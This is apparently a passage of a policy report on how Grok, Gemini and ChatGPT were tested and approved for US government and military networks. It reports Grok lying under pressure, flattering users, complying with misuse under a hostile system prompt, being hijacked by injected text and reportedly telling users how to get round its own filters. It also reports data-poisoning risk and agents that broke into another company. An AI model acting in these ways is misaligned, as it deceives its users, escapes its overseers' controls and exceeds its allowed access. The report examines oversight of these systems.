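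Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated six days later, 14 July. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) also gives 14 July as the date the model reached the European market. The company may have timed the card for European customers, though the matching dates could be a coincidence. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day that model was released.

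The tests themselves changed so often that few results can be followed through all four of the main cards.

| Measure | Grok 4, Aug 2025 | Grok 4.20, Apr 2026 | Grok 4.5, Jul 2026 | Grok 4.6, Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% | 1.1% (new test) | 0.93% |
| Harmful requests answered after a jailbreak | 0–1% | 0–2% | 0.73% (new test) | 0.04% on standard jailbreaks |
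| Malicious agent tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | 14% | 30% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hijacking attacks that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 2% | 33% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lies under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 27% (modified test) | 0.67% (new grading) | 1.9% |
| Giving in to a user's wrong answer | 7% | 3–4% | 0.01% (new test) | 0.04% |
| Political bias | 0.36 average score | Not reported | 20.4% of answers or pairs | Not reported |
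| Virology troubleshooting | 60–71% (text questions only) | 54% | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Biological weapons knowledge (WMDP-Bio) | 87–88% | 91% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Practice hacking challenges (CyBench) | 43% | 53% | Not reported | Not reported |

The AgentDojo result should worry a government office most. An assistant that reads letters, applications and web pages will sometimes read text written to mislead it, and the success rate of such attacks rose from one in 50 with Grok 4 to one in three with Grok 4.20. In the 4.20 card, xAI printed Grok 4's scores beside the new model's for honesty, overconfidence and dangerous knowledge, but not for AgentHarm or AgentDojo, so a reader has to open the 2025 card to see that the results got worse. The comparison may not be exact, because Grok 4's score depended on a warning in the system prompt, whereas xAI describes the protection in Grok 4.20 mainly as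 training. Losing the warning could explain some of the difference.

xAI concluded that Grok 4.20, with its safeguards, did not pose significantly more risk than earlier models. It promised to look into further protections for agents, such as real-time monitoring. The next two cards leave out both agent tests, so they offer no way to tell whether the problem went away.

xAI also ran simulated scenarios in which it pressed the model to misbehave. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of scenarios, up from 16% for Grok 4. xAI put this down to the new model following instructions more closely. That is usually what a customer wants, but it gives more influence to whoever writes the instructions for a government version. Other results from these scenarios improved: Grok 4.20 less often encouraged users' delusions or acted against their interests.

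Starting with Grok 4.5, xAI stopped counting an answer as a lie when the model was obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, since a false statement made in character is not a lie. But xAI did not publish a score for Grok 4.20 under the new grading, so nobody can tell how much of the drop in the dishonesty rate, from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, came from better behaviour and how much from more lenient grading. The rate then rose to 1.9% for Grok 4.6, which xAI graded the same way as Grok 4.5.

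The political bias measure disappeared in April, returned in a different form in July and disappeared again in August. SpaceXAI described Grok 4.5's 20.4% bias rate as "contained" but did not define the word or publish a limit. The earlier card reported average severity rather than a rate, so the two scores cannot be compared to tell whether Grok had improved since 2025.

The company has also corrected its cards after publication. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* originally stated that the company had tested the model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons with the normal safeguards on. The revised version states that the tests were run without safeguards, yet the scores are identical. The difference matters because filters can hide part of what a model knows. Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, the company corrected four sets of results, including those for hacking, self-harm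 and honesty. Prompt corrections are welcome, but an agency should record which version it relied on.

Most of SpaceXAI's safety tables compare Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.5, including where the newer model did worse. Grok 4.6 resisted standard jailbreaks better and refused every dangerous request about biology and chemistry in the company's own tests. But it complied with 3.9% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 1.5% for Grok 4.5.

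Outside testers examined early versions of Grok 4.20 for weak refusals and deceptive behaviour, and an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 for hacking ability. xAI reports that the hacking testers "corroborated" its own results, but does not name them or include their findings.

### The safety framework

xAI's published safety framework became less specific between December 2025 and June 2026. In the version of 30 December, xAI (2025) named the public tests it would use for dangerous knowledge, hacking, honesty and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and set two numerical limits for deployment. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie on fewer than half of the MASK questions.

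The honesty limit was very loose. A model that lied on just under half of the questions would have met it, as would Grok 4, which lied on 43%. The biology limit was stricter, but it depended on an internal set of questions that outsiders could not run. Still, readers could compare both limits with the results in the next card, and xAI planned to add more limits.

The version of 30 June 2026 no longer included either number or the names of the tests. xAI (2026) instead promised to use suitable benchmarks, apply a safety margin and release a model only if it found the risks "acceptable". Harmful manipulation joined weapons, hacking and loss of control as a main area of risk. The company would make a full assessment at least once a year, and might run smaller ones after events such as a model update or a serious incident. These additions are useful, particularly the checks after an incident,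 but readers can no longer tell which result would stop a release.

Six weeks later, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge. Neither published version of the framework gives a threshold for dangerous knowledge. The December limits covered how often a model answers restricted questions and how often it lies. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the experts' average, so the company's threshold must be well above expert level. A buyer would have to ask SpaceXAI for the threshold to check the claim.

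### The sexualized images

Grok gained a "spicy mode" for sexual content in the summer of 2025, and by the end of the year people were using Grok to sexualize photographs of real people, including children. A study that Virginia later cited in court estimated that Grok produced and posted about three million sexualized images on X between 29 December and 8 January, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*. The study estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

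xAI issued its December framework on the second day of that period. In it, the company pointed to Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, because staff could watch public conversations and respond quickly to new risks. Events in the following days cast doubt on this. Watching in public can reveal a failure, but by then other people have already seen and copied the images.

On 22 January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable". The children's advocacy group reviewed the mobile app, the website and the Grok account on X, and criticized the age checks and content moderation. Because the review tested consumer products, it provides little evidence about a version with no image generator, but the harm was taking place in the products it covered.

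Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and related companies on 23 November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that the states acknowledge that the companies apologized and promised stronger moderation, but argue that the promises did not solve the problem. They allege that only two or three people were left on the team that tested Grok's safeguards. Oregon says more than 90% of xAI's reports of suspected child exploitation initially lacked details that investigators needed. Virginia claims that Grok sometimes told users how to get around its filters. 444's *Két amerikai tagállam beperelte Musk cégét* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on Reuters, adds Virginia's claim that the filters were inconsistent and that users could easily avoid the words that triggered them.

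No court has ruled on these allegations. SpaceX responded that it had strengthened its protections, with automated systems that screen requests and check images before users see them. It also cited continual testing, action against accounts that break its rules, and reports to the police.

xAI's system cards could not have settled the dispute. In the 4.20 card, three months after the episode, the company noted that Grok could generate images through a separate tool, but gave no results for the images it produced. The Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards report that the models complied with 0.0% of requests in a child-safety test. Both models produce text, so that score describes how they answer written requests and not what an image generator draws. It is quite possible for the score to be accurate and for the states' complaint to be well founded.

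### xAI's case for deployment

xAI has never published a single document arguing that Grok is safe enough for government. The case has to come from its announcements, cards and public statements, together with what the Pentagon has said about the product. It amounts to three claims: the company fixed the faults, officials get a separate version, and Grok is useful.

xAI published little evidence that its fixes worked. After July 2025, it changed Grok's prompts and published them, which let outsiders see the changes, but it did not publish a test showing that antisemitic answers had become rarer. For the images, it described new filters but gave no failure rate from before or after the change. The cards offer better evidence on other dangers, especially weapons, for which xAI has repeatedly reported high refusal rates. A buyer could fairly conclude from the cards that Grok rarely answers a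 direct request for help with a biological weapon, but not that it will avoid another episode like the one in July.

There is a reasonable argument for a separate government version, because an official's assistant has no need to post on X, generate images or look up Musk's opinions, and removing those functions would remove some of the ways Grok failed. xAI advertised custom models from the start. Fields (2026), in *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, referred in a sworn statement in June 2026 to a "Grok Gov Model" with functions tailored to military planning, logistics and personnel management.

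None of the four main cards gives results for a government model. The Grok 4.6 card lists where customers can use the model, including programming tools and Microsoft Office, but no government platform. It also states that the extra filters for weapons and self-harm run only on "some deployment surfaces". Under both versions of the framework, xAI may offer its models' full functionality only to selected groups, including government agencies. A government version might therefore have fewer restrictions than the public one.

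xAI predicted in 2025 that Grok would make everyday government services faster and help with unsolved scientific problems, but gave no measurements. Stanley later gave a figure, stating that Grok had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Stanciuc (2026) called the claim alarming in *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*.

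Stanley made the statement to support the government's effort to keep a data centre near Memphis running, after the NAACP, a civil rights organization, accused xAI of illegally polluting the air there. He had a reason, then, to stress how much the military needed Grok. His figure measures speed, but it does not show how often Grok was wrong, how many of its errors people caught, or how quickly the same staff would have worked without it. In the 4.20 card, from April 2026, xAI had warned against using the model for high-risk work, including safety-critical systems, without appropriate human oversight and expert checks. In Fields's report, Stanley does not say what checks the military made in those three minutes per target, or which version of Grok it used.

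## Grok in federal agencies and classified systems: approval after internal warnings

xAI published no safety results for Grok 4 until 20 August 2025, so a federal buyer that summer had to trust the company or run its own tests. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases on behalf of other federal agencies, ran its own. Most of what the public knows about the results comes from press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials.

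### How GSA tests a model

GSA approves models by family, so it planned to judge Grok 3 and Grok 4 together. Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, described the process in an August 2025 interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Testers first run a model without a system prompt to see how it behaves by default. They then add a system prompt, followed by a "negative" one, apparently meant to provoke bad behaviour. A safety board then reviews the team's results and considers whether the family meets its standards.

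There is good reason to vary the prompt when testing a model, because a test with a single well-written prompt would miss faults like the one behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July. FedScoop links those posts to an instruction, apparently added to Grok's system prompt, not to "shy away" from certain claims.

Suppose testers send a model 200 hateful requests in each condition, and it complies with 2 under the ordinary prompt, 20 with no prompt and 120 under the negative one. An office that writes one good prompt and locks it can expect a failure rate of about 1% on requests like these, while one that lets every team write its own instructions also has to consider the 10% and 60% failure rates. These numbers are invented. Whitman gave no real ones and did not say what score a family needs to pass.

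Whitman said GSA was only evaluating Grok and had not started using it. His team could access Grok 3 because it had become available on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A model on Azure may have different filters and instructions from the product xAI sells directly, so the results might not fully apply to that product.

GSA also runs USAi, a website where agencies can try models from several companies before buying. According to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*, a model goes through three evaluations before it appears there: a safety evaluation (for instance, whether it produces hate speech), an evaluation of how well it answers questions, and red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. USAi has its own safety reviewers, and agency administrators can see GSA's evaluation data. The site opened in August 2025 with models from Anthropic, OpenAI,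 Google and Meta, but not Grok.

### The 42-cent offer

GSA appears to have come close to a deal with xAI before it had finished testing Grok. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* reports that they met on 4 June 2025 and that a service agreement on a reseller's website included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". Grok then produced antisemitic posts. Wired reported that the plan fell through, and two of its unnamed sources blamed the posts. GSA said only that a model's absence from its listings was not a final decision.

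The deal went ahead on 25 September, when GSA announced that any federal agency could buy 18 months of access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents, with xAI engineers to help set them up. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar offers at $1 a year.

An unnamed GSA official described the safety review in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. GSA's AI safety team had analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4, with help from data scientists in the Office of the Chief Data Officer. The team tried to reproduce the July failures, tested for systematic bias and looked for a root cause. It gave the results to the chief data officer's office, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. The official added that GSA was still monitoring the model and running safety benchmarks.

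This is more testing than many buyers would do, but the official's account leaves a lot out. The official did not say whether the team reproduced the failures, and did not mention the safety board that Whitman had described or Grok 4 Fast, the second model in the offer. GSA may have counted Grok 4 Fast as part of the Grok 4 family, although a cheaper model built for speed can behave differently from Grok 4. Staff from the office that made the decision had also helped with the tests.

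In its own announcement, GSA gave no safety results and did not mention the guidelines. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads its purchasing arm, said widespread access to advanced AI was essential to an efficient and accountable government. GSA also offered agencies an "upgrade path" to subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and the Pentagon's Impact Levels, which suggests the 42-cent version did not yet meet those security requirements.

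Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) reported that the administration had approved Grok for official use at every agency. This overstated the deal. GSA had made Grok easy to buy, but an agency still had to authorize the system and approve each use. Because Grok cost only 42 cents, however, nobody had to defend the purchase in a budget meeting, where someone might have asked about its safety tests.

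GSA was offering Grok to the whole government while keeping it off USAi, its own service. Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok on flagship AI*, a summary of a Fast Company article, attributes this to continuing internal safety tests. Grok was still missing from USAi in February 2026, largely because of safety concerns, according to sources in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

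The two positions are compatible in principle. Listing a product for sale and hosting it on USAi are separate decisions, and USAi has its own reviewers. The September clearance was also conditional. GSA's team later criticized Grok's behaviour in "unguarded configurations", which probably means with weak instructions or none. A model can pass with a careful system prompt and fail without one, as in the invented example above. The most likely explanation is that GSA thought Grok 4 acceptable under certain conditions and would not host it where those conditions might not hold. GSA has not confirmed this, and later versions of Grok may have needed new tests.

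If that explanation is right, the agencies that bought Grok needed to know the conditions. According to Briefly, GSA did suggest prompts that staff could use to tell their AI assistants to stay factual and nonpartisan and never knowingly deceive a user. These prompts work only if staff remember to use them.

Few civilian offices seem to have taken up the offer. According to AIChief, Reuters reviewed more than 400 federal uses of AI with a named vendor and found Grok or xAI in three. Agencies do not name the vendor for every use, so the real number may be higher.

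### The internal warnings

The Wall Street Journal published its article on 27 February 2026, four days after news broke that the Pentagon would allow Grok on classified systems. The article described warnings from inside GSA, the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks.

A GSA team that studies AI had told top officials in a report that Grok's safety failures were not limited to unusual cases but "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance". Futurism, summarizing the same article, adds that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that the concerns reached the agency's head, Ed Forst. GSA officials were still told to put xAI's logo on USAi, and they did, although visitors could not use Grok there.

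The Pentagon had doubts about Grok as early as the Biden administration, when its Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of it. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that the office had found it hard to trace xAI's training data and considered Grok's safeguards weak and out of line with federal standards for responsible AI. They also said xAI had not done enough red teaming of its own technology.

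In a classified study in November 2024, the NSA reviewed several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, such as Claude. The findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The review took place about eight months before xAI released Grok 4, so its conclusions may not apply to later models. It is also unclear whether the concerns were about the model itself or about how xAI handled data.

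More recent tests found Grok more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, according to people who had reviewed it in government. In data poisoning, someone plants false or manipulated material in the data a model relies on. For example, an adversary might fill obscure websites with invented reports about a port and wait for a developer to collect them for training. The model could repeat them long afterwards to an analyst with no reason to suspect an attack.

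Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in mid-February. His team had sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems, questioning whether it met government ethics standards. He left partly because safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. When The Wall Street Journal contacted him, Johnson pointed to a post in which he praised his team and wrote of "impossible situations". The parts of the post that the newspaper quoted did not mention Grok.

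The newspaper's sources give very different kinds of support for these claims:

| Claim | Public basis |
|---|---|
| GSA's team found "unsafe compliance" | A quotation from an internal report; unnamed people say it went to top officials |
| Safety concerns kept Grok off USAi | Unnamed people for the reason; anyone could see that Grok was missing |
| The NSA found security concerns specific to Grok | Unnamed people familiar with a classified review |
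| Grok is more vulnerable to data poisoning | Unnamed people who reviewed it in government |
| The Pentagon's AI office declined to use Grok, partly over weak red teaming | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Johnson left partly over safety | Unnamed people for the reason; Johnson confirmed only that he had left |
| GSA followed its established review procedures | Gruenbaum, in a named statement |

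In his statement, Gruenbaum said that GSA evaluates models rigorously and meant to keep Grok "on schedule". He did not deny that the report existed or that its findings were accurate.

The complaint about compliance is the best supported. Branch recalls in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that, after the July 2025 posts, Musk himself said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". xAI's own tests, published in April 2026, also support it. Grok 4.20 complied twice as often as Grok 4 with prompts that encouraged misuse, and attackers hijacked it far more often. Hijacking differs from data poisoning, so that result supports the general worry about manipulation more than the specific claim about poisoning. Grok 4.20 is also probably newer than the version GSA had tested.

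Some officials who looked at Grok found it good at playing an enemy in war games, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources. A model that goes along with almost any instruction could be useful in that role but a liability in other work.

### The Pentagon's decision

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced at SpaceX's headquarters on 12 January 2026 that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks. At the time, several governments were taking action over Grok's sexualized images. Hegseth promised leading AI models on "every unclassified and classified network" and aimed to add Grok by the end of the month, according to BGR's *The Pentagon Is Integrating Elon Musk's Grok AI Days After Huge Controversy* (2026). He also wanted to give AI systems data from two decades of military and intelligence operations. He justified the wider strategy by saying the Pentagon needed to experiment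 faster and remove bureaucratic barriers.

On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the agreement, citing an anonymous defense official, as NBC News noted. The Pentagon was then threatening to penalize Anthropic, whose Claude it had already used in operations, for insisting on limits to military use. xAI had agreed to let the military use its models in all lawful scenarios, The Wall Street Journal reports. Public accounts of the decision give this concession far more attention than any test of Grok.

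Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded to the reported warnings by calling xAI one of America's "national champion" AI companies. He expected to deploy Grok "in the very near future" on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI assistants.

That statement is hard to reconcile with the Axios report, which described Grok as already available on the military's unclassified systems. Both would be true if some unit had Grok on another unclassified system and the department had not yet added it to GenAI.mil. Alternatively, Axios may have reported a planned deployment as a completed one.

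The sources conflict more seriously over Grok's use in the war with Iran, which began in late February, according to Asia Times. On 16 March, TechCrunch reported that the Pentagon had "onboarded" Grok to classified infrastructure but that the model was "not yet being used" in a classified setting, according to Claw Times, which cites statements from the department. On 15 June, the government submitted the sworn statement in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Grok with helping to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

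Given the known dates, both accounts could be true. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes Stanley on the 96 hours but does not date them. If they came after mid-March, there is no conflict. If they were the opening days of the war, the March statement was wrong or covered something narrower, such as Grok as a chatbot for staff. Stanley described a "Grok Gov Model" inside Maven, the military's software for analysing intelligence and planning strikes. Asia Times quotes him as saying the military relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, so someone at the Pentagon could have known about the chatbot but not about the version in Maven. The department would have to give the dates of the strikes to settle the question.

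Stanley called the model one of only four advanced proprietary models that could support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. He also said it had features "found in no other frontier AI model". In a passage quoted in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), he argued that the military would find it harder to carry out its mission and keep pace with its adversaries if xAI could not keep improving the model.

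Stanley leads the office that reportedly did not want to use Grok under Biden. xAI may have fixed the problems since then, as it had released several new models and begun publishing test results. The office may also have accepted the risk or given more weight to having another supplier. In the passages the Justice Department quoted, Stanley does not address the earlier objections.

Grok reached GenAI.mil on 31 August, seven months after Hegseth's target. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT were both authorized at IL5, for sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon credited Grok to Starshield AI and no longer used xAI's name. Grok was helping to plan strikes through Maven before most staff could use it for office work on GenAI.mil, because officials authorize each computer system separately, and approval to run a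 model on one does not extend to another.

The department suggested modest uses for the new assistant, such as market research for purchasing staff and supply-chain management, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. A mistake in these tasks would usually do much less harm than one in choosing a target. But the platform had drawn more than 1.7 million users since December, so even a rare fault could affect many people.

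### The objections and the officials' reasons

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has tried to have Grok removed from the whole federal government. In October 2025, it and other groups asked OMB, the White House budget office, to suspend Grok, arguing that GSA's deal broke the government's own rules on AI safety and neutrality. J.B. Branch, who works for Public Citizen, explains this argument in *The US Government’s Use of Elon Musk’s Grok AI Undermines Its Own* (2025). In February 2026, the group sent OMB its third letter, signed by more than 30 organizations, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

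In his essay on suspending Grok, Branch makes a legal case that agencies are obliged to pause its use. OMB's guidance tells agencies to keep checking an AI system after they approve it, and to stop using it if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. Branch argues that critics had warned about Grok's weak safeguards months before the sexualized images appeared, and that later tests cast doubt on xAI's fixes. A pause would need no new law, would not presume wrongdoing, and would be easy to reverse if a review found Grok acceptable.

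Branch's claim that the government can suspend Grok is better supported than his claim that it must. OMB's strict requirement to stop using an AI system applies only to high-impact uses and excludes national security systems, where the military put Grok to its most serious use. Much of Branch's evidence also concerns image generation in xAI's consumer products, a feature that a government version might not include.

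Branch expects some readers to object that all language models have flaws, and he answers that faults in other models do not excuse Grok's. That is true, but a buyer still has to choose between the models on offer. The NSA's reported comparison may support his argument better, because it suggests that Grok had security problems its competitors did not.

In early 2026, six Democratic senators led by Jon Ossoff asked Hegseth what would stop Grok from promoting antisemitism or producing sexual content on military networks, and how his department would protect private data. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats question Pentagon’s use of Grok AI given record of antisemitism* reports that they cited Grok's record of denying the Holocaust and producing deepfake pornography of children.

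Officials have mostly answered with arguments about need. An unnamed War Department official told Vincent that a range of models would give troops "the tools they need" and keep the department from depending on a single company. President Trump made a similar argument in a national security memorandum on 5 June. The argument is serious, especially after the break with Anthropic, but it supports having several suppliers and would apply equally to any competent company willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. The same official said the department was moving at "wartime speed". Neither point addresses the findings that reportedly came from GSA and the NSA.

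In a letter to Hegseth dated 15 March, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) requested the classified agreement, the department's communications with Musk and xAI, and a summary of the concerns raised by GSA, the NSA and Johnson. She asked how the department had dealt with each concern and what would prevent leaks, data poisoning and mistakes in targeting. Finally, she asked whether the department had put Grok through test and evaluation, its normal process for new equipment, and if so, what it had tested. She requested answers by 30 March, unclassified as far as possible.

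Some of her evidence is weaker than her questions. She cited hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations that had turned up in Google searches. That is a poor record for a company handling sensitive information, but a closed military network would not expose its conversations to Google. The more relevant danger on such a network is that Grok might show one user information that only another user is cleared to see, and a test could check for that.

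There appears to have been no public reply. On 2 July, Warren wrote to the Pentagon again. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) cited agreements for classified networks that the department had announced on 1 May, and raised its purchases of commercial data about Americans. By then, Stanley had told a court under oath that the military was using Grok in combat. In the passages the Justice Department quotes, he gives numbers of munitions and targets but does not say how the Pentagon tested the model.

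## Gemini and ChatGPT on military networks: what security authorization tests

When the Pentagon gave its staff Gemini and later ChatGPT, it advertised that both had an IL5 authorization, which covers sensitive unclassified data. Both run on GenAI.mil, a portal for the department's roughly three million military personnel, civilians and contractors.

### The portal

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. In *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) offered staff free training and promised an "AI-first" workforce. More than a million people used the portal in its first two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.

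Military Times (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Navy made GenAI.mil the mandatory generative AI platform for its sensitive unclassified work and told commands to move to it by 30 April. The portal is authorized for controlled unclassified data, but Navy guidance still forbids staff to enter personal or health information. Keeping that information out therefore depends partly on users following the rule.

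ChatGPT took longer to arrive. Work on a military version began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected a launch in early July. ChatGPT Mil opened on 31 August, the same day as Grok. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the launch followed months of security testing. The seven months also included engineering work, so they don't show how long the testing took.

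ChatGPT Mil can read files, organize projects and run custom GPTs, assistants that users set up with their own instructions. OpenAI suggested using it to plan disaster relief or draft transport requirements. A defense official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work, which is a personal preference and not a test result. Pentagon and OpenAI officials said they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat.

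### What an IL5 authorization examines

An IL5 authorization starts with the cloud company. Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview* explains that DISA, the agency that manages the Pentagon's cloud approvals, assesses the company's security against a published guide and can then grant a provisional authorization to host military work. For IL5, assessors use FedRAMP's "High" set of security controls plus the Pentagon's own, according to the overview.

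The military office using the cloud must choose a suitable service from DISA's catalogue and configure it properly, according to STIG Viewer (2024), a site that lists military security rules. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) also requires some controls to be included in the contract.

The assessment covers four main areas:

- **Hosting.** Assessors check where the servers are and how the company separates military data from other customers' data. Engineers built ChatGPT Mil in an environment apart from the commercial model.
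- **Access.** They check who can log in, how users prove their identity and what each account can reach.
- **Data handling.** They check encryption, storage and who can read the stored data. OpenAI says data on GenAI.mil stays in the government environment and does not train its public or commercial models.
- **Monitoring.** Assessors also look at how the company will find new weaknesses and report break-ins, and this work continues after approval. DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015), an early edition of the guide, already had sections on ongoing assessment and continuous monitoring.

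A former defense official told Nextgov that the NSA also looks for ways that attackers could get into the GenAI.mil environment or the model could get out.

Suppose a supply officer uploads maintenance reports for 50 trucks and asks which ones are unfit to drive. Nine are unfit, but the model lists only seven. The officer logged in correctly, the reports stayed encrypted and the system recorded the exchange. Every security control worked, but two trucks with bad brakes will still join the convoy. Finding this fault before launch would require testing the model on reports with known answers and counting its mistakes, and none of the four areas includes such a test.

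Login rules and logs also don't measure how often the model would help an authorized user who makes a harmful request, such as asking for help with a crime. The login rules keep unauthorized people out, and the logs may later identify the user who made the request.

Security controls do more to contain agents. An agent that can only read a maintenance database cannot delete records, however badly it behaves. But if it has permission to edit them, access controls won't stop it from making a mistaken edit. The NSA's search for ways the models could escape comes closest to testing the models' own behaviour, and it addresses a real danger, since agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The former official did not explain, though, whether the NSA had the models try to escape or only examined the environment for gaps.

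An IL5 authorization is therefore good evidence about how well data is protected, some evidence about what an agent could reach, and almost no evidence about whether an answer is true. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* also notes that the approval does not address which model is more accurate or better suited to a task. The Pentagon may have tested the answers separately, but it has not published any results. The former official said that preparing a model includes anticipating what users will ask, which could involve trying out such requests.

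Other military reviews of AI have also focused on security. The Department of the Air Force says independent assessors checked the cybersecurity controls on NIPRGPT, the Air Force's earlier chatbot. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the department's cybersecurity risk management process to AI systems. Congress then required a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), a machine-written summary of the law. The Pentagon has a guide to wider AI risks on its Tradewinds site, but it contains recommended practices, not binding rules.

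### Published evidence about the two products

In its launch announcement, the Department of War made one specific claim about Gemini's accuracy, which was that the model's links to Google Search would make its outputs "reliable" and dramatically reduce the risk of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The department also mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question.

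These methods can help because they give the model a source, so it does not have to rely on memory. It can still misread the source or find a bad one. If adding search cut a model's wrong answers on 200 test questions from 40 to 10, that would be a large improvement, but one answer in 20 would still be wrong. A user would want to know the remaining error rate, preferably on military paperwork, but the department gave no error rates.

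By May 2026, users had typed tens of millions of prompts into GenAI.mil. If one answer in 1,000 contained a serious mistake, 20 million prompts would produce 20,000 answers with serious mistakes.

The department also told Congress in May that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, according to Military Times. The job normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The writers probably used Gemini, since ChatGPT was not yet on the platform. The time saved is impressive if the order was good, but Military Times does not report its quality or how many errors the writers had to fix.

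The Department of War's announcement of ChatGPT Mil covers its IL5 accreditation, main features and intended office work, but includes no results on accuracy, refusals or agents. Google and OpenAI both publish safety reports on their public models. To consult the right report, staff would need to know which model version GenAI.mil was running, and neither of the department's launch announcements identifies it.

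Sources also disagree about how far the military versions kept their public safeguards. Common Cause (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in a February letter about congressional oversight that OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lift their standard safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes safeguards in both the model and the platform, "supporting all lawful uses". Both accounts could be partly true, since a company might drop some of its usage rules and filters but keep the refusals it had trained into the model.

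### The agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks: SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic, then in a dispute with the department over limits on military use, was not among them. Some early reports listed only seven, and Oracle (2026) published a separate announcement the same day.

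The agreements cover networks at IL6, for data up to secret, and IL7, for highly restricted classified data, according to MeriTalk. Little is public about what an IL7 authorization requires. The extra protection mainly concerns secrecy, although staff on these networks may also use a model for more dangerous work. The department said the tools would help personnel make decisions in "complex operational environments".

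The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will supply their technology for "lawful operational use" but describes no tests or safeguards. As evidence that military AI is working, it cites the number of people using GenAI.mil and says the tool has cut many tasks from months to days.

"Lawful operational use" limits use to what the law allows, but each contract could set narrower limits. Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters story carried by Hiru News. In February, OpenAI published parts of a contract that combined "all lawful purposes" with specific restrictions. The May announcement does not show whether the other companies negotiated similar restrictions.

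In a letter to Hegseth dated 6 July, Senator Warren (2026) requested the full terms of all eight agreements and an explanation of any differences between them. She asked how the department chooses a model for a given task, what internal tests it uses to compare models' accuracy, and how it checks targeting information that AI produces. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a public model that outsiders could use to judge what it might supply.

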